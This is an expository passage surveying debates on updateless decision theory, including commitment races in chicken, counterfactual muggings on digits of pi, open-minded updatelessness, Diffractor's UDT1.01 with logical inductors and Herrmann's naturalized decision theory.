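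The agent only partly understands these rules when it chooses one, and it has never thought about most of the facts they cover. A crude rule, such as ignoring any message that contains a certain word, is easy to predict. A rule that has a copy of the agent read each message first is more discerning, but the agent can't easily predict it, and the copy may react badly to what it reads. The agent also learns things by working out what a rule would let through, so at every step it must either examine a rule further or adopt it.

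An agent may also be able to infer a fact it ignores from other facts it knows. For example, an agent that ignores the 10,000th digit can still infer whether that digit is even if it knows whether the first 9,999 digits and the first 10,000 digits have even sums. Soto doubted that refining the model would help much in choosing what to ignore.

### Commitment races

The same conflict arises between agents that can predict each other. Macé, Clifton and Kollin use a game of chicken in *Open-minded updatelessness*. A driver gets 0 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −10 in a crash.

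If a cautious driver waits to find out what the other driver will do and responds to that, an opponent who foresees this will go straight. The cautious driver will then give way and earn −1. If the driver instead visibly commits to going straight first, an opponent who is still free to choose will swerve. Let q be the probability that the opponent will go straight whatever happens. Committing has an expected payoff of −10q, which is better than −1 when q is below 10%.

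Suppose both drivers start with q at 5%. Each values committing at −0.5 and caution at −1, so both commit and both get −10. Either could have avoided the crash by learning more about the other. But a driver who discovers that the other has committed will want to swerve, and an opponent who can predict this has a reason to commit. A driver can learn enough to want to swerve just by thinking about what a sensible opponent would do. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before thinking any further. Demski describes two updateless agents in this position as racing to make "the most uninformed decision".

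A commenter on Soto's post noted that commitments of this kind help an agent only if others can predict it better than chance, and that an agent can easily make itself hard to predict by basing its choice on a random number or some obscure detail of its past. This protects a driver from exploitation but also prevents the driver from scaring others into swerving.

Soto compares early commitment to a gamble in which the agent stakes everything on its prior. Gamblers who stake only part of their wealth tend to last longer than those who always maximise their expected winnings, and agents that keep updating might last longer for the same reason. But these agents might also lose most of their resources by giving way, so Soto doesn't know which kind would survive.

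Soto doubts that most superintelligences will settle on the same well-defined, high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily without commitment races, as some people hope. Soto denies that this is more than 80% likely and personally puts it below 50%, though these estimates are opinions and don't rest on a calculation. Soto also thinks strong updateless commitments, as currently understood, would be rather bad news because they make such races harder to avoid.

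### Updating on computations only

One commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggests that an agent should update on the results of computations but not on observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which should limit commitment races. It would still pay in a counterfactual mugging decided by an ordinary coin, and it would still cooperate in the predictor problems that the commenter considers common in real life.

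In the mugging with a digit of pi, this agent refuses to pay once it has computed that the digit is even, and so gives up $45 on average. The commenter accepts the loss because such muggings seem rare, and because an agent that expects one could build another agent to face Omega in its place.

Soto had several objections. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between learning about the world and working something out. The commenter saw no difficulty, since the agent can have a prior over universes, ignore its sensory input, and use whatever it calculates internally. But then an agent that read the digit off someone else's screen would presumably pay, while one that calculated it would refuse, although both know the same thing.

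Soto also argued that other agents may commit early even if this one doesn't, and that building a substitute is itself a commitment the agent must make before it has thought much. Soto thought bargaining often has the same structure as the mugging. The commenter replied that in Soto's examples, ignoring one's own reasoning seemed to lead to disaster, and asked for a realistic case in which it helps. The exchange ended without one. Chicken is such a case if opponents nearly always give way, because a committed driver then gets close to 0 and one who keeps thinking gets −1.

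### Gains for oneself and gains for other possible selves

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes all-upside problems, like Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent itself gains by being updateless, from mixed-upside problems, like the mugging, where only another possible self gains.

Demski suggests using a different mechanism for each type of case. One would handle all-upside cases perfectly, with guarantees that don't depend on a prior. The other would offer a weaker guarantee in mixed cases, where Demski expects "messiness and compromise" like that in policy selection. An agent with only the first mechanism takes one box in Agent Simulates Predictor and refuses to pay in the mugging with a digit. An agent with both pays when its compromise prior makes the digit uncertain enough.

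It is unclear how much mathematics that prior should contain. Demski asks what an agent should do if the mugging depends on whether a large number is prime, since the agent could run many quick tests for likely primes and has no obvious point at which to stop. Suppose the number is near $10^{20}$, and Omega asks for the usual $10 if the number is composite and rewards agents that would have paid if it is prime. Paying is again worthwhile if the probability that the number is prime exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%.

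About 2.2% of numbers of that size are prime. If the agent's prior includes the fact that this one is odd, the figure rises to 4.3%. Ruling out 3 as a factor makes it 6.5%, and ruling out 5 makes it 8.1%, so the agent should still refuse. Ruling out 7 brings it to 9.5%, and now the agent should pay. A complete test then shows that the number is composite, and an agent whose prior includes this result should refuse.

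One commenter proposed that the agent should instead consider how Omega came to choose its question. Demski replied that an agent avoids wanting to rewrite itself only if it chooses its policy using its own prior. It shouldn't pay $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world it always thought incredibly unlikely, just because Omega thought that world likely. Participants still saw some use for the proposal when Omega picks true and false statements equally often by a fair process. Paying might then be part of a good overall policy even when the statement turns out to be absurd. As in average decision theory, the answer depends on which other cases the agent groups with this one.

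Demski concluded that the right theory may have to be reflectively stable without being fully updateless in mixed cases, or give up reflective stability and get its benefits some other way.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent can make a bad commitment because some possibility never occurred to it. Macé and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about possibilities the agent already has in mind. In their version of chicken, a predictor moves first, and a driver, Alice, sees its move before making her own. A normal predictor foresees her policy and swerves only if she would go straight even after seeing it go straight. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight. If Alice gives the crazy predictor a prior probability p, always going straight has an expected payoff of −10p and giving way has a payoff of −1, so she should give way if p is above 10%.

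Suppose Alice commits to going straight before she has thought of crazy predictors. She expects the predictor to swerve, but it goes straight, and she realises that it may be crazy. A closed-minded agent would keep going. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of this possibility at the start, and follows the policy that was best under that prior. If Alice decides that p should have been ½, going straight was worth −5 and swerving was worth −1, so she swerves.

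She still isn't updating in the usual sense. If she decides that p should have been 5%, going straight was worth −0.5, so she keeps going. She does this even though only a crazy predictor would go straight against such a policy, which means she is about to crash.

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness by going straight to make her think of the crazy predictor. If her revised p is ½, she swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 from the same predictor. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that refuses to revise its policy whenever revising would let others exploit it. That agent gets 0 from the normal predictor, but its policy is worth −5 under the revised prior. They prefer the exploitable agent, and argue in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* that it loses no expected value by revising, because it does what would have been best under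 the prior it now thinks it should have started with.

Macé and colleagues leave uncertainty about mathematics aside, but one can apply their rule to the mugging. Finding out that the digit is even doesn't give the agent a new possibility to consider, so an open-minded agent whose prior had even odds pays. It might later realise that Omega could be choosing only digits it already knows to be even. If the agent decides that this should have had a prior probability s, a policy of paying was worth

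$$45(1-s) - 10s = 45 - 55s$$

dollars, and the agent refuses if s is above about 82%.

Demski's *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* starts from a harder case, in which Omega repeats the mugging many times on a single coin flip. A fully updateless agent that gives the coin even odds values paying each request at $45. If it loses the flip, it will have paid $1,000 after a hundred requests and will still be willing to pay. An open-minded agent would also keep paying unless the repetition made it think of something new.

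Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness accepts the trade-off and looks for partial commitments that seem safe. A commenter replied that an agent can stop being open-minded if it has specific evidence that open-mindedness will hurt it, and that without such evidence it has no good reason to expect harm. Macé and colleagues list reasons an agent might close its mind. Open-mindedness may take more computing, or the agent may expect to acquire beliefs it doesn't now endorse. Others may also find a closed-minded policy easier to predict, which makes it a more effective threat and gives agents a reason to race again.

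### Guarantees when little information is harmful

In the forum post sequence *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tries to make updateless decision theory practical for agents with limited computing power. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the sequence lists only five.

Diffractor starts from the ordinary reason for thinking before acting. Suppose one option is worth 0.5, and another will turn out, after some thought, to be worth either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Choosing now is worth 0.5, while thinking first is worth ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, logical inductors come to believe that waiting is better, provided that choosing an action now is worth no more than the agent expects its later self to think that action is worth. This assumption is doubtful, and it fails if an opponent can see a commitment made today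 but isn't clever enough to predict what the agent will decide tomorrow.

Under this algorithm, the agent uses its current beliefs to judge how an action affects the future. To judge effects on branches that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of the latest stage that didn't yet know which branch it would be in. In the mugging, that stage gave the digit even odds, so the agent pays the $10. But what the agent learns later can still change its decision. Suppose it finds, when Omega asks, that it needs the $10 for something worth $200 to it. A half chance of losing $200 outweighs a half chance of winning $100, so it keeps the money.

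Diffractor also proposes a condition under which an agent outgrows foolish early beliefs. Let μ(h) be the probability of a history h, and let $m_b(h)$ measure how much the agent's action after h influences what happens at an earlier point b. Writing $h_{1:i}$ for the first i observations of an endless history, the condition is

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{m_b(h_{1:i})}{\mu(h_{1:i})} = 0.$$

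If each new observation halves the probability of the history and quarters its influence on b, the ratio after i observations is $1/2^i$ and the average goes to zero. The fraction of occasions on which the agent obeys its self at b then goes to zero too. The condition fails in an environment that rewards the agent for following one fixed policy and punishes any departure, however late. An agent that starts out believing it is in such an environment may follow that policy forever, because no observation can rule out that its choice affects a prediction made at the beginning.

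Soto reports that Diffractor has unpublished results showing that updateless policies aren't that hard to compute and do well in the long run. Diffractor assumes that the environment contains few facts that are harmful to learn. Soto's argument is consistent with these results because it applies to environments without this limit. Which of the two is relevant depends on how common such facts are.

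The fifth post of *UDT1.01* discusses how much mathematics an early stage should be allowed to use. It describes an inductor that can answer questions about sentences of any length and thinks for a time proportional to the length of the question. A quadrillion has only three more digits than a trillion, so the agent gets hardly any more time for a question about the quadrillionth digit of pi than for one about the trillionth. It can't compute either digit, so it pays. If Omega asks about the third digit of pi, or whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent knows the answer almost at once and refuses to pay.

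This is the kind of dividing line that Demski couldn't find, but where it falls depends on how Omega words the question. If Omega spends months describing the digit's position as "1 + 1 + 1" and so on, the agent has months to compute the digit, and it refuses.

Diffractor has traders start with short sentences and carry their unspent money on to longer ones. A sentence's price can depend only on the prices of sentences no longer than it, from the same day or earlier, so the inductor can compute any one price in a finite number of steps. But the prices of short sentences can't respond to the prices of much longer ones, which blocks some of the usual arguments that prices will be consistent. Early prices for extremely long sentences are also bound to be poor.

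Another problem is that traders can move a price for fractions of a cent, so they could convince the agent that its current action has a large influence on the past and lock it into bad decisions. Diffractor suggests making traders bid for influence in an auction, so that a false claim would cost them real money, but hasn't worked out how to do this. None of Diffractor's attempts to run UDT1.01 on a logical inductor succeeded.

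### Updating on everything

According to Soto, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann would drop counterfactuals and update on everything. An agent that does this refuses to pay in the mugging, whether Omega uses a coin or a digit of pi, and so gives up $45 on average in both cases. But it doesn't have to choose an early stage of the inductor or decide which facts to ignore.

Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, models an agent that sees itself as both a decision-maker and part of the natural world. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, require a theory of such agents to cover everything the agent can think about, including its own actions, without making the agent rank events it considers impossible. They object that Leonard Savage's classic theory fails both requirements, because it keeps actions separate from the events that have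 probabilities and makes agents compare absurd options, such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

They prefer a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the expected utility of any proposition A is

$$U(A) = \frac{v(A)}{P(A)},$$

where P is probability and v is a measure of desirability. Propositions with probability zero have no utility at all. Herrmann and colleagues don't discuss the mugging, but their second requirement suggests a case for refusing. Once the agent has proved that the digit is even, "the digit is odd and Omega pays $100" has probability zero. An agent that doesn't rank impossible events has no reason to pay $10 for it.

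The same requirement causes trouble in the 5-and-10 problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take the 10, taking the 10 has no defined utility, so the agent can't compare it with taking the 5. Herrmann thinks the framework still needs an account of how an agent comes to see itself as controlling something.
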